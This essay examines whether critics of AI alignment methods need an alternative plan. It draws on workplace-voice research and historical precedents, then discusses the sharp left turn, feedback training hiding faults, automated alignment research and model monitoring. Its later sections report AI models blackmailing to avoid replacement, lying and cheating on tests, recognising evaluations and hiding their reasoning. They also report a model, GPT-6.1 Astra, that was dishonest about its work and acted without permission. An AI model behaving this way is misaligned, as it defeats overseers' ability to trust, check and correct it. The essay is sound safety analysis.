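The alternative in these experiments is another explanation of what happened, not another course of action. Someone who doubts that a model's good test results show good values can explain the results by saying that the model detected the tests. Like arson in the experiments, this fills the gap left by the rejected explanation, and it can be checked. A new training method would not explain the test results. If the research on corrections carries over to technical disputes, it supports asking critics to explain why a method appears to work, but it provides little evidence about whether they need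 a research programme.

### Speaking up at work

Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh (2012), in *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, distinguished suggesting improvements ("promotive voice") from pointing out harmful practices or mistakes ("prohibitive voice"). They surveyed 239 employees of a Chinese retail company twice. Employees who felt obliged to bring about improvements were more likely to make suggestions later. Whether they pointed out problems depended most on psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak without being punished.

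In their 2017 meta-analysis of research on speaking up at work, Melissa Chamberlin, Daniel Newton and Jeffery LePine found that employees who suggested improvements tended to get better performance ratings, while those who pointed out problems tended to get worse ones. These are correlations, and some employees may complain because their work is going badly. But the ratings may also be biased, because supervisors usually give them and may have caused the problems that employees pointed out.

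Warnings can be useful even when the people who raise them are rated poorly. In *The Content of the Message Matters* (2017), Alex Ning Li and colleagues studied 88 production teams. Teams whose members made more suggestions improved more in productivity, while teams whose members raised more problems improved more in safety, apparently because they monitored each other's work more closely. An organisation that cares mainly about preventing accidents therefore has particular reason to protect people who raise problems without proposing solutions.

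Many managers tell their staff not to bring them problems without solutions. The rule discourages idle complaints and makes people think before they speak. James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found that many employees follow such a rule without being told. One of the beliefs they identified was that a person needs solid data or a solution before speaking up. People who held this and similar beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent. The study didn't test what happens when a manager announces the rule, but doing so seems unlikely to make those employees speak up more.

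The rule also filters out more of the warnings about serious problems than about minor ones. Suppose that employees notice ten problems. Eight are minor, and the person who notices one has an 80% chance of knowing how to fix it. Two are serious, and that chance is only 10%. A manager who enforces the rule will hear on average about 6.4 minor problems and 0.2 serious ones. Serious problems make up 20% of what employees notice but only 3% of what the manager hears, so the manager may conclude that things are going well.

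One remedy is to ask for solutions without requiring them. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report hazards confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. On the form, NASA invites them to say what might prevent a recurrence, but they can report a hazard without having a solution.

### From business cases to alignment research

Students judging a business case are a poor model of a research field. The case lasts a few hours, and as Simko points out, all the information comes from one source. Schweiger and his colleagues had experts to judge the answers, whereas people disagree about how to recognise good alignment research. The students also didn't have to live with the results of their decisions.

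The most important difference between these experiments and AI alignment is how hard it is to find an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the second half of a group can produce a counterplan in an hour by reversing the first half's assumptions, whereas MIRI spent years looking for a method of alignment it believed in and found none. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of a counterplan when one is easy to produce. In a field that required critics to have an alternative, some would stay silent for lack of one, but the experiments couldn't measure this effect because they assigned people to be critics.

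Experienced researchers might also get more from a rival programme than students get from a rival business plan, because researchers can work on it for years and discover things neither side expected. This possible benefit is a reason for a field to pay some of its members to develop alternatives, but an experiment lasting an afternoon could not detect it.

The experiments more closely resemble a single decision about a training run, such as the one OpenAI's senior leaders make after reading a safety case and the dissent from it. Much like the managers in the 1989 experiment, these leaders are a small group with limited time and a plan that some of them want to approve. The managers made better decisions when someone attacked the plan, and the researchers found no further improvement when the critic also proposed an alternative.

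## Precedents from medicine, cryptography, physics and neural networks

Experiments on small groups can't show how a whole field responds to criticism that comes without a replacement, because the response may take decades. Several fields have faced such criticism, and for each we can ask what the critics claimed, whether they had anything better, what the field did, and what happened as a result.

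### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the wrong part of the heart. Those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. Two of the newest were encainide and flecainide. According to Pink Sheet, a newsletter on the drug industry, American doctors wrote 586,000 prescriptions for them in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988.

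Nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats kept people alive. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to stay on the drug that had worked or take a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gave the results for encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated.

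The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as doctors intended, but more of the patients taking them died. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found this especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat in the first place.

The investigators concluded that doctors should not give either drug to people with few or no symptoms after a heart attack. They had no better way to suppress the beats and couldn't explain the extra deaths. They had only compared the drugs with a placebo, which was enough to show that these patients were safer without the drugs.

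The investigators took their patients off both drugs in April 1989. More than 200,000 other people were taking them, and the manufacturers asked doctors to reconsider each case. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, recommended beta blockers for patients whose hearts still pumped fairly well. Trials had found that these older drugs helped people survive after a heart attack, apparently for some reason other than suppressing extra beats. So a better treatment already existed for many patients, although the trial had not produced it.

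That advice doesn't tell us what patients actually got, but sales figures give a rough idea. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) reports that sales of drugs of this type fell by 75% after the trial. These drugs had held at most a fifth of the market for heart-rhythm drugs, so the whole market should have shrunk by about 15% if nobody had switched to another one. It shrank by only 12% in 1990, even though it had already been shrinking by 3% or 4% a year, so some patients probably moved to older rhythm drugs. As Maloney pointed out, nobody had tested whether those drugs helped people survive either.

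The trial continued with moricizine, which had not shown significant harm so far. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems. They stopped this part early too, in 1991, and the patients on moricizine had also tended to do worse.

Without the placebo group, the harm would have been very hard to see. A doctor with 22 such patients would have lost one more in ten months than without the drug, and would have had no reason to blame the drug for the death of someone with a damaged heart. National statistics didn't help much. Thomas Moore claimed in his book *Deadly Medicine* that the drugs had killed as many people as a war. Anderson and colleagues checked this against American death rates from coronary disease, which fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to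 103 in 1990. The rate did not rise above the trend when the drugs arrived or drop below it when doctors stopped using them. Anderson and colleagues could rule out 6,000 extra deaths a year, but a smaller number could easily go unnoticed in figures like these.

The investigators had said they didn't know whether their result applied to other kinds of patient, but many doctors acted as if it did. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning for people who have had heart attacks, but argues that doctors went on to avoid the drug in several other heart conditions that the trial never studied. Other people may apply a critic's claim too broadly even when the critic states it narrowly.

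### MD5 and SHA-1

Cryptographers treat an attack on somebody else's design as a contribution in its own right. One example is Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues' work on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. When people sign a file digitally, they usually sign only the fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. An attacker who can create a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one can get someone to sign the harmless file and then attach the signature to the harmful one.

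Collisions always exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, so a good hash function just has to make them too hard to find. Suppose fingerprints are $n$ bits long and an attacker computes $k$ of them. That gives about $k^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/2^n$. The attacker can expect a match when

$$\frac{k^2}{2}\times\frac{1}{2^n}\approx 1,\quad\text{or}\quad k\approx 2^{n/2}$$

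ignoring a small factor. SHA-1, which was the usual standard at the time, has 160-bit fingerprints, so a collision should take about $2^{80}$ computations.

In 2004 Wang and her colleagues presented collisions for MD5, an older function that was still widely used. Anyone could check them in a moment by running MD5 on both files. The following year Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) described a way to find collisions in SHA-1 with fewer than $2^{69}$ computations, about two thousand times less work than the design was supposed to require. That was still too much computing for them to have found an actual collision, but other cryptographers could check the reasoning. In *SHA-1 Broken*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier said he thought SHA-1 was finished for digital signatures, but that the attack did not affect uses where collisions don't matter, such as a common method of checking that nobody has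 altered a message.

The attackers did not offer a new hash function, but in 2020 Wang shared a Levchin Prize with Marc Stevens, who had extended this line of attack (CWI, *Levchin prize for Marc Stevens’ groundbreaking work on hash functions*, 2020). The field has good reason to reward such work, because nobody knows how to prove that a practical hash function is secure. Cryptographers trust one only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. If they listened only to attackers who had a better design, they would have much less reason to trust the functions that survive.

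The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets such standards for the American government, had already published a replacement, the SHA-2 family of functions, in 2002. In 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use only SHA-2 for them after 2010. It also started a competition to design another family in case SHA-2 was broken too. The winner became SHA-3 in 2015. The attacks did lead to a new design, but other people produced it.

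The weakened functions stayed in use for years, even with a replacement ready. In 2008, four years after the MD5 collisions, researchers used MD5 to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures tell web browsers which sites to trust. In 2012 investigators discovered that the espionage software Flame had used a forged MD5 signature to pass itself off as a Windows update. Its developers had found their own version of the attack and kept it secret.

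SHA-1 lasted even longer. Researchers at CWI, a Dutch research institute, and Google produced the first collision in 2017. NIST (2022) gives users until the end of 2030 to stop relying on SHA-1 for protection, 25 years after the 2005 attack. Some of this delay did no harm, since SHA-1 remained safe enough for a few purposes and people still needed it to check old signatures. But much of the delay came from the difficulty of updating software and devices worldwide. A critic who supplies an alternative should not expect people to adopt it quickly.

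### Mercury's orbit

Physicists kept Newton's theory of gravity for more than half a century after they knew that its prediction of Mercury's orbit was slightly wrong. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little with each orbit, mostly because of the pull of the other planets. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that about 38 seconds of arc per century remained unexplained (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb later corrected this to 43.

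In 1846, Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by working out where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. He kept Newton's theory when he tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit too, and suggested that a planet, or a ring of smaller bodies, inside that orbit caused them. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades. Several people thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting.

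The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance $r$. If it weakened as $1/r^{2+\delta}$ instead, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit would move forward by about $\pi\delta$ radians each time round. Mercury goes round about 415 times in a century, so 43 seconds of arc comes to about $5\times10^{-7}$ radians per orbit, and

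$$\delta\approx\frac{5\times10^{-7}}{\pi}\approx 0.00000016$$

Hall published this in 1894, and Newcomb adopted it for a while as the best available correction. It fitted Mercury because Hall had chosen $\delta$ to fit. Later work on the moon's motion ruled it out.

Einstein explained the shift in November 1915 with his general theory of relativity. It predicts an extra advance per orbit of

$$\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

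where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how stretched it is. All of these were already known, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. For Mercury the result is 43 seconds of arc per century.

In 1880, someone with no rival theory could have correctly said that Newton's law and the known bodies of the solar system did not give the right orbit for Mercury. They would have had much weaker grounds for saying that the law was false. The same kind of discrepancy in Uranus's orbit had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, so it was sensible to guess that another unseen planet, Vulcan, was affecting Mercury. Einstein's theory later supplied the grounds for blaming Newton's law instead. This is probably the best case for the comparative view.

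Keeping Newton's theory did almost no harm in the meantime. Its prediction for the closest point of Mercury's orbit to the Sun was off by about 9,600 kilometres per century, roughly twice the planet's width. Astronomers knew the size of the error and could correct for it, and they had good reason to expect the theory to keep working for everything else they used it for.

### String theory

String theory describes particles as vibrating strings far too small for any existing accelerator to detect. Two books attacked it in 2006. In *Not Even Wrong*, Peter Woit argued that string theory made no testable predictions. In *The Trouble with Physics*, Lee Smolin argued that it had taken too many of the jobs and too much of the money in theoretical physics, given how little it had achieved.

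String theorists often answered that theirs was "the only game in town". This is a decent reason for a physicist to work on the theory, since people have to work on something. But it doesn't answer Woit's objection that the theory makes no testable predictions, because a lack of rivals doesn't make a theory easier to test. The no alternatives argument for string theory is also weak if universities mostly hired string theorists, as Smolin complained, because then physicists had not looked very hard for alternatives.

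Woit had no theory of comparable scope to offer at the time. Smolin had helped develop one, loop quantum gravity, in which space comes in discrete pieces, and this gave his opponents something else to argue about. Many answered that loop quantum gravity was in worse shape than string theory, because nobody had shown that it reproduces ordinary space and Einstein's equations at large scales. That may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether too many of the jobs had gone to string theorists. To argue that they had, Smolin needed only to show that some of the money would do more good elsewhere.

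Twenty years later, no experiment has settled the matter. The Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful accelerator, has not found the extra particles that many string theorists hoped to see. This doesn't refute string theory, which allows those particles to be too heavy for the collider to produce. The theory's mathematics has also become useful in other parts of physics. Some string theorists have tried to work out what the theory forbids, and a few of their conjectures suggest that dark energy, which makes the universe expand faster and faster, should change over time. Recent surveys of galaxies contain hints that it does, but other theories could explain this too. Loop quantum gravity has no experimental confirmation either, and Woit is still a critic. Most physicists outside the dispute can ignore it because nobody's safety depends on which side is right.

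### Perceptrons

The critics in the perceptron controversy of the 1960s had a rival approach to promote. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network. It multiplied each input by a number called a weight, added up the results, and output "yes" if the total was above a threshold. A training rule adjusted the weights whenever the output was wrong.

At a press demonstration in 1958, a simulation of Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and got 97 out of 100 correct. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes that Rosenblatt complained about the press coverage and often acknowledged what his machines could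 not do.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to prove what they could not do. They published the results in *Perceptrons* (1969). One task was parity, which means telling whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. The simplest version has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and the network should say yes when exactly one of them is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a threshold $t$, this requires

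$$w_1>t,\qquad w_2>t,\qquad 0\le t,\qquad w_1+w_2\le t$$

The first two conditions imply that $w_1+w_2>2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $w_1+w_2$ is also greater than $t$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights work, so no amount of training will help. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind. They showed that to compute parity, or to tell whether a shape is in one piece, a single-layer perceptron needs units that take in more of the picture as the picture grows.

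Adding a layer removes the difficulty. If an extra unit $a$ switches on only when both inputs are on, the network can output yes when exactly one input is on, by testing whether $x_1+x_2-2a$ is above one half. But at the time, nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but they called for research to confirm or reject it and said that someone might find a powerful theorem about training such networks.

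In the 1980s researchers showed that back-propagation could train networks with several layers, and today's language models have many layers. The proofs in *Perceptrons* still hold, but its guess about networks with several layers was wrong. Much of what the newspapers promised in 1958 has also come true, including machines that recognise faces and translate speech, though it took far longer than Rosenblatt's admirers expected.

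Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in early neural network research and found that the field was already in trouble by 1965 or 1966, before the book came out. His history suggests that the familiar story, in which the book killed this research for more than a decade, is too simple. Stanford Research Institute's neural network project ran out of money in 1966, and its members went to work on a robot that used symbolic methods. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main projects, had moved on to problems such as antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Navy's research office, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book was published. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had far more to spend, had already chosen symbolic AI. Government money for science in general was also growing more slowly from about 1965,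 and the military increasingly wanted practical results.

Still, the book's arguments may have done more harm than its publication date suggests. Olazaran says that many of them were well known by the mid-1960s and had contributed to the crisis long before 1969. He describes the book itself as the last push. Most of his evidence about funding is what people remembered twenty years later, and several of those people had taken sides in the dispute, so we can't use it to determine how much money neural networks would have received if Minsky and Papert had not made their arguments.

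Minsky and Papert had an alternative to neural networks. Minsky was a leader of symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and the two approaches competed for the same funding. Papert later admitted that there was some hostility behind their research, and that they were partly trying to stop funding from going to projects they thought were misguided. He also mocked the popular version of the story, retelling it in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI is a jealous sister who wants a rich lord's money for herself and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her rival.

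The theorems are still true, but the presence of a rival may help explain why people read so much into them. Olazaran argued in 1996 that the official story, in which the book had shown that neural networks were a dead end, owed a lot to symbolic AI researchers' need to justify their own position. He belongs to a school of sociology that doubts whether technical superiority ever settles a scientific controversy. Even without accepting that view, one can see that a proof about networks with one layer became a reason to give up on networks with several, at a time when symbolic AI researchers were ready to take the money.

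In this case the critics fully met the comparative view's demand, and the field still made a serious mistake. Lakatos would have told the field to keep a few people working on neural networks, and a few did carry on.

### What alignment has in common with these cases

The critics' lack of an alternative did not decide the outcome in most of these cases. It seems to have mattered less than whether people could safely stop, how quickly errors showed, and whether the critics had proved their point.

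| Case | Did the critics have a replacement? | Could people safely stop? | How quickly did errors show? | Was the criticism proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs | No, but beta blockers existed | Yes, for most patients | Within months, but only in a randomised trial | Yes, for the patients studied |
| MD5 and SHA-1 | No, but SHA-2 existed | Yes, slowly and at some expense | Secret attacks could go unnoticed | Yes |
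| Mercury | Not until 1915 | They had no need to | At once, and the error was tiny | The discrepancy was, its cause was not |
| String theory | Smolin did, Woit did not | Yes | Perhaps never | Mostly not |
| Perceptrons | Yes, symbolic AI | Yes, but useful research was lost | The mistaken guess took over a decade to show | Only for networks with one layer |

A doctor who stopped prescribing flecainide protected her own patients, whatever other doctors did. Alignment is more like the move away from SHA-1. A website that switched to SHA-2 was still exposed for as long as browsers accepted SHA-1 signatures, because an attacker who could forge one could still pose as that website. Website owners were safe from this only after all the main browser makers had stopped accepting such signatures, around 2017. In the same way, a developer that stops training more capable systems prevents the harm its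 own systems would do, but other developers' systems could still harm everyone. It helped that there were only a few main browser makers and that none lost much by switching. AI developers would lose far more by stopping, just as the Challenger engineers' managers felt they had a lot to lose by delaying the launch until warmer weather.

Some alignment failures show up quickly, such as sycophancy in a chatbot that millions of people use. The heart drugs are a better guide to the failures that worry pessimists. Doctors saw that the extra beats had gone and inferred that the patient was safer. Developers can see that training has made a model's bad behaviour rarer, and they may be inferring in the same way that the model is safer. If the training has only taught the model when to behave well, the usual measurements will keep improving while the danger stays the same or grows.

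The doctors settled the question by comparing deaths among people who did and did not get the drug. Researchers can do something similar with model organisms by training away their visible bad behaviour and then testing whether it comes back in situations the training did not cover. This would be good evidence about models of that size, but weaker evidence about systems much more capable than people. Nobody would want to run the trial on those systems, because enough of them would have to fail for the difference to be statistically reliable.

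Flame is another reason not to be much reassured by a lack of visible failures. Its designers benefited from keeping their attack secret, so the people relying on MD5 signatures could not learn from it until someone caught the software. Astronomers studying Mercury had a much easier task because nobody was hiding the evidence from them. Detecting a model that conceals its aims would be more like detecting Flame.

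Critics of alignment methods usually have weaker evidence than Wang, who could give people two files to check for themselves. Critics can sometimes demonstrate a failure in a particular model or test, but nobody can demonstrate the failure of a system that doesn't exist yet. Their broader predictions are closer to Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert knew as much about the subject as anyone and had just proved important theorems about simpler networks, but their guess was wrong. Their mistake should make pessimists less sure that present methods can't be extended to more capable systems. Optimists who expect the methods to extend are also guessing about systems nobody has built.

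Doctors' trusting encainide and flecainide for too long was the worse mistake, because patients died. Those who gave up on neural networks too early lost some years of research, which others later made up for. Giving up research on a method such as feedback training is therefore closer to the perceptron case, while relying on the method is closer to the case of the heart drugs.

We can't estimate how often critics without an alternative are right from five cases chosen for their interest. Even if five such criticisms had been picked at random and all had turned out to be correct, the true rate could easily be much lower than 100%. If the rate is $r$, the chance of five out of five is $r^5$, which is still 5% when $r$ is 55%. The selection also favors successful critics, because people remember Wang for attacks that worked and have forgotten most of the critics whose objections failed. Forbes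 and Maxwell had no replacement either, and the theories they gave up on turned out to be largely right. To measure the rate, someone would have to record a field's criticisms as people make them and check years later which were correct.

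## Two criticisms of present alignment methods, examined

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experiments on weak AI systems will not show developers how to align strong ones. Other critics object to the plan of having AI systems do much of the alignment research. Neither group offers another method that it expects to work. To find out whether this weakens their criticism, we can check whether any step in either argument requires a rival method.

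### From weak systems to strong ones

Yudkowsky's version, in *AGI Ruin*, starts from the "first critical try", the one chance developers will get to align a system capable of killing everyone. They can't train such a system by letting it do dangerous things and penalising it afterwards. They have to train and test where failure is survivable, and the good behaviour has to carry over to situations where failure would be fatal.

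A weak system never has a real opportunity to overpower its developers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. Other problems may appear only as systems become more capable, such as a system behaving well to deceive its developers during training. Yudkowsky suggests that, if we know nothing else, we might guess that this deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems. About half of the problems would then appear after developers could no longer trust that good behaviour was sincere.

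So far Yudkowsky has only pointed to a gap between good behaviour in a weak system and good behaviour in a strong one. He and Soares also predict failure, because they expect a system's capabilities to generalise further than its alignment. If a system has false beliefs, its predictions go wrong and training corrects the beliefs, so many different tasks teach it the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable corrects its goals. A system with a slightly wrong goal may earn full reward in every training case and pursue something else later.

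*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) illustrates this sharp left turn with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games and simulations to follow instructions in English, let people shut them down and answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more capable, keeps everything it has learned about how to think accurately, and starts trying to avoid shutdown.

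Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want food and sex. Once they were clever enough to understand the difference, they invented contraception. This is a single case, and natural selection had no foresight. Soares grants that people who can see the problem coming and adjust how they train AI have a better chance.

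He also denies thinking that alignment is extraordinarily difficult. He considers it a normal scientific problem and is pessimistic because almost nobody is working on what he sees as the central part. So he is making a recommendation as well as a prediction, and to support the recommendation he needed the comparison of research agendas that he published next.

Neither the gap nor the prediction depends on whether a rival method exists. Inventing a better method would not change how good a guide OpenMind's games are to a much stronger system. The new method would face the same objection, because developers would have tried it only on safe systems before using it on a dangerous one. They would need some other reason to trust it, such as a well-supported theory of how training shapes a system's goals. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind about the sharp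 left turn.

### What developers can learn before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted much of Yudkowsky's case. He thought powerful AI systems had a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that people might not agree about the danger until it was already serious. He also agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought they could still learn useful things from experiments and failures before then.

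Yudkowsky conceded in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. The disagreement is therefore about how much of this information will still apply to stronger ones. He even described how to get more of it by predicting later problems, producing them early on purpose and solving them in the laboratory. Researchers who build model organisms do something like this. But he doubted that researchers would predict all the dangerous problems, or that their solutions would carry over.

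How much this doubt matters depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose there are ten dangerous problems, and for each one developers have a 90% chance of predicting it and a 90% chance that their solution carries over. The chance of handling all ten is

$$(0.9\times 0.9)^{10}\approx 12\%$$

If both figures are 99%, it is about 82%. This assumes that the problems are independent and that missing any one of them is fatal. Developers with several overlapping safeguards could dispute the second assumption.

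Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argued that trial and error can fail even if AI never makes a sudden leap. He compared feedback training to a manager who pays programmers to reduce the error messages he sees. The programmers fix some faults and stop reporting others. In the same way, people reward a model when its work looks good to them, so training can remove the faults they notice and leave the ones they overlook.

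Suppose a model has 100 faults and reviewers can notice 80 of them. Feedback training removes 90% of the noticeable faults and 10% of the rest, which leaves 8 noticeable faults and 18 hidden ones. The model now has 26 faults instead of 100, but the hidden share has risen from a fifth to more than two-thirds, so developers learn less from a clean review. Wentworth is right that feedback training makes the remaining problems harder to find, but it doesn't follow that developers would be better off without it.

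He also pointed out that people may not know what to test for. In his example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of how well it generates power would not have led them to ask.

Wentworth therefore recommended that researchers concentrate on cases where trial and error isn't enough to align AI, since people will probably survive if it is. Suppose trial and error has a 70% chance of being enough, and people survive in 95% of those cases but in only 10% of the others. Work that helps only where trial and error is enough can add at most $0.7\times 0.05$, or 3.5 percentage points, to the overall chance of survival, while work that helps only where it fails could add up to $0.3\times 0.9$, or 27 points.

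That is a good reason to look for such work, but 27 points is only the most that it could gain. A researcher who doesn't know how to make progress without feedback may achieve more by pursuing the 3.5. The 95% also holds only if someone keeps doing the ordinary testing and repair. Wentworth's recommendation therefore depends on having something better to do, although his argument about hidden faults does not.

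Some people argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities, not the other way round. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out both cases and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. If this is right, evidence from closely supervised chatbots can't settle what will happen with systems that work alone for weeks.

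### How the argument has fared since

In November 2025, Hubinger revisited three ways he had thought training might produce a misaligned model. At the beginning of 2024, he had estimated a 5–10% chance that the initial training on text would by itself cause a catastrophic problem. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because larger models trained this way still behaved like predictors of text, with no goals of their own. Pessimists should revise their arguments in this way when they see new evidence, and Hubinger did not need a rival method to do so.

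He had estimated a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned character the model had learned from its training text. Developers had since seen this happen, but the misaligned models were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad reasoning. He expected later models to hide it better. The insiders who told Mills in 2026 that some models already do this may have seen early cases, but their claim remains unconfirmed.

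He worried most, at 20–25%, about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit. A model that does well at these may learn to seek money and influence for almost any purpose, and then behave well in training to protect whatever goals it has. In 2025 he thought developers had hardly begun to train models this way, so their good results so far were weak evidence about its risks.

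Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, was more hopeful. Early in 2025 he had written a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic because he was nervous about models that lied and cheated on tests, but he now thought the memo had aged badly. Anthropic measures alignment mainly with automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, its models improved greatly between May and November. Simple changes to the training data nearly eliminated one group of failures, which had included blackmailing people to avoid being replaced.

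A sceptic could say that the models had only learned to recognise the audits. Leike had some evidence against this for one model, Opus 4.5. His colleagues found a set of training data that was making it more aware of being tested. After they removed the data, the final model was less aware of tests and behaved better. Leike still called the audits very imperfect.

These results count against anyone who predicted that developers would be unable to manage the misbehaviour of 2025's models, but much less against Soares, who had written that systems would score better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. Leike himself says that developers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models do, and that many present techniques will no longer work the same way once they can't.

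Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave a slightly different account in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He thought developers had arguably already passed the point where human supervision alone could keep models safe. He wrote that alignment had kept improving anyway, partly because developers could use models to monitor other models. He considered this perhaps the best news so far.

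If Barak is right, the current approach has already passed part of the test that Leike thinks is still to come. They may mean different things, since a person can understand any single page of a model's work and still be unable to read a million pages. Using models as monitors solves the problem of quantity, but it solves the problem of understanding only if the monitors are honest. Barak warns that if models began to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment. He also thinks that alignment is improving too slowly for the growing stakes.

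Six months later, alignment got worse in one important case, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it was dishonest about its work and acted without permission. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. It sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra was meant to do complex work with less human help.

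Astra is a counterexample to the idea that more capable models will automatically be better aligned. It also fits Hubinger's worry about long tasks, although OpenAI has not said what caused the problem. It supports Soares less than it may seem to, because he expected alignment to look good until it suddenly failed, whereas Astra looked bad in tests and OpenAI found out in time. People who trust in testing and repair would expect a visible failure like this from time to time.

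OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. If Wentworth is right, training the model until it passes the same tests may remove only the failures those tests detect. Good results on tests the trainers never used would be much better evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI can run such tests whether or not its critics have another way to train models.

### The objection to automated alignment research

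Leike still largely places his hope in the idea behind the plan he helped write in 2022, that people could build an AI system they can trust to do alignment research for them. The system would be only about as capable as a human researcher, so people could still check its work. It could then work out how to align its successors, provided people could eventually have done so themselves.

One critic holds that people can see the current plan for alignment is bad without a specific argument against it. Developers admit that they don't know how to solve the alignment problem, they intend to solve it with a method that nobody has ever used, and failure could kill everyone. The critic concludes that building very capable systems on this basis is unacceptable.

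This is a claim about what people should do, and it places the burden of proof on the developer. It would be a poor argument against trying the method in research, because every new method starts out untried and a difficult problem may need one, but it is a much better argument against relying on the method to make superintelligence safe. The best defence of the plan that the critic can think of is that other companies would otherwise build superintelligence with even worse methods. The critic thinks this defence is wrong, but wants developers who believe it to admit that their plan is dangerous and say they would support a worldwide halt. Judging the defence requires comparing the plan with a halt and with what other companies would do, not with a new alignment method.

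In a more detailed version of the objection, five things have to go right. AI progress has to be slow enough to leave time for the work. AI systems have to become good at alignment research before they become dangerous. People have to be able to tell them what to do and check the results. The problem has to be solvable through a great deal of competent work, without a rare stroke of genius. And developers have to spend the time on alignment rather than on making their systems more capable.

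If each of these five conditions has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the plan has a 17% chance of meeting them all. At 90% each, the chance is 59%. A long list of conditions can make any plan look hopeless, so each one needs its own evidence. Some may be stricter than necessary, since AI systems that solve only part of the problem could still leave people safer. But the argument is a prediction, and people can test its conditions one by one without knowing of another plan.

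The condition about checking results also limits how much AI can speed up the work. Suppose people spend a share $f$ of a project's time judging results, AI systems do everything else almost instantly, and people need $k$ times as long to judge the AI systems' work as their own. The project can then go at most

$$\frac{1}{fk}$$

times as fast. If judging takes up 30% of the time and AI work takes twice as long to judge, the limit is only 1.7. If judging takes up 5%, the limit is 10. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste now take up only a very small part of his team's time, which favours the higher figure. But that share was measured while people did much of the work themselves, and they could trust their own results more easily.

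### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute made the objection precise in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They worry that even honest AI researchers could produce a convincing argument that a new model is safe when it is not.

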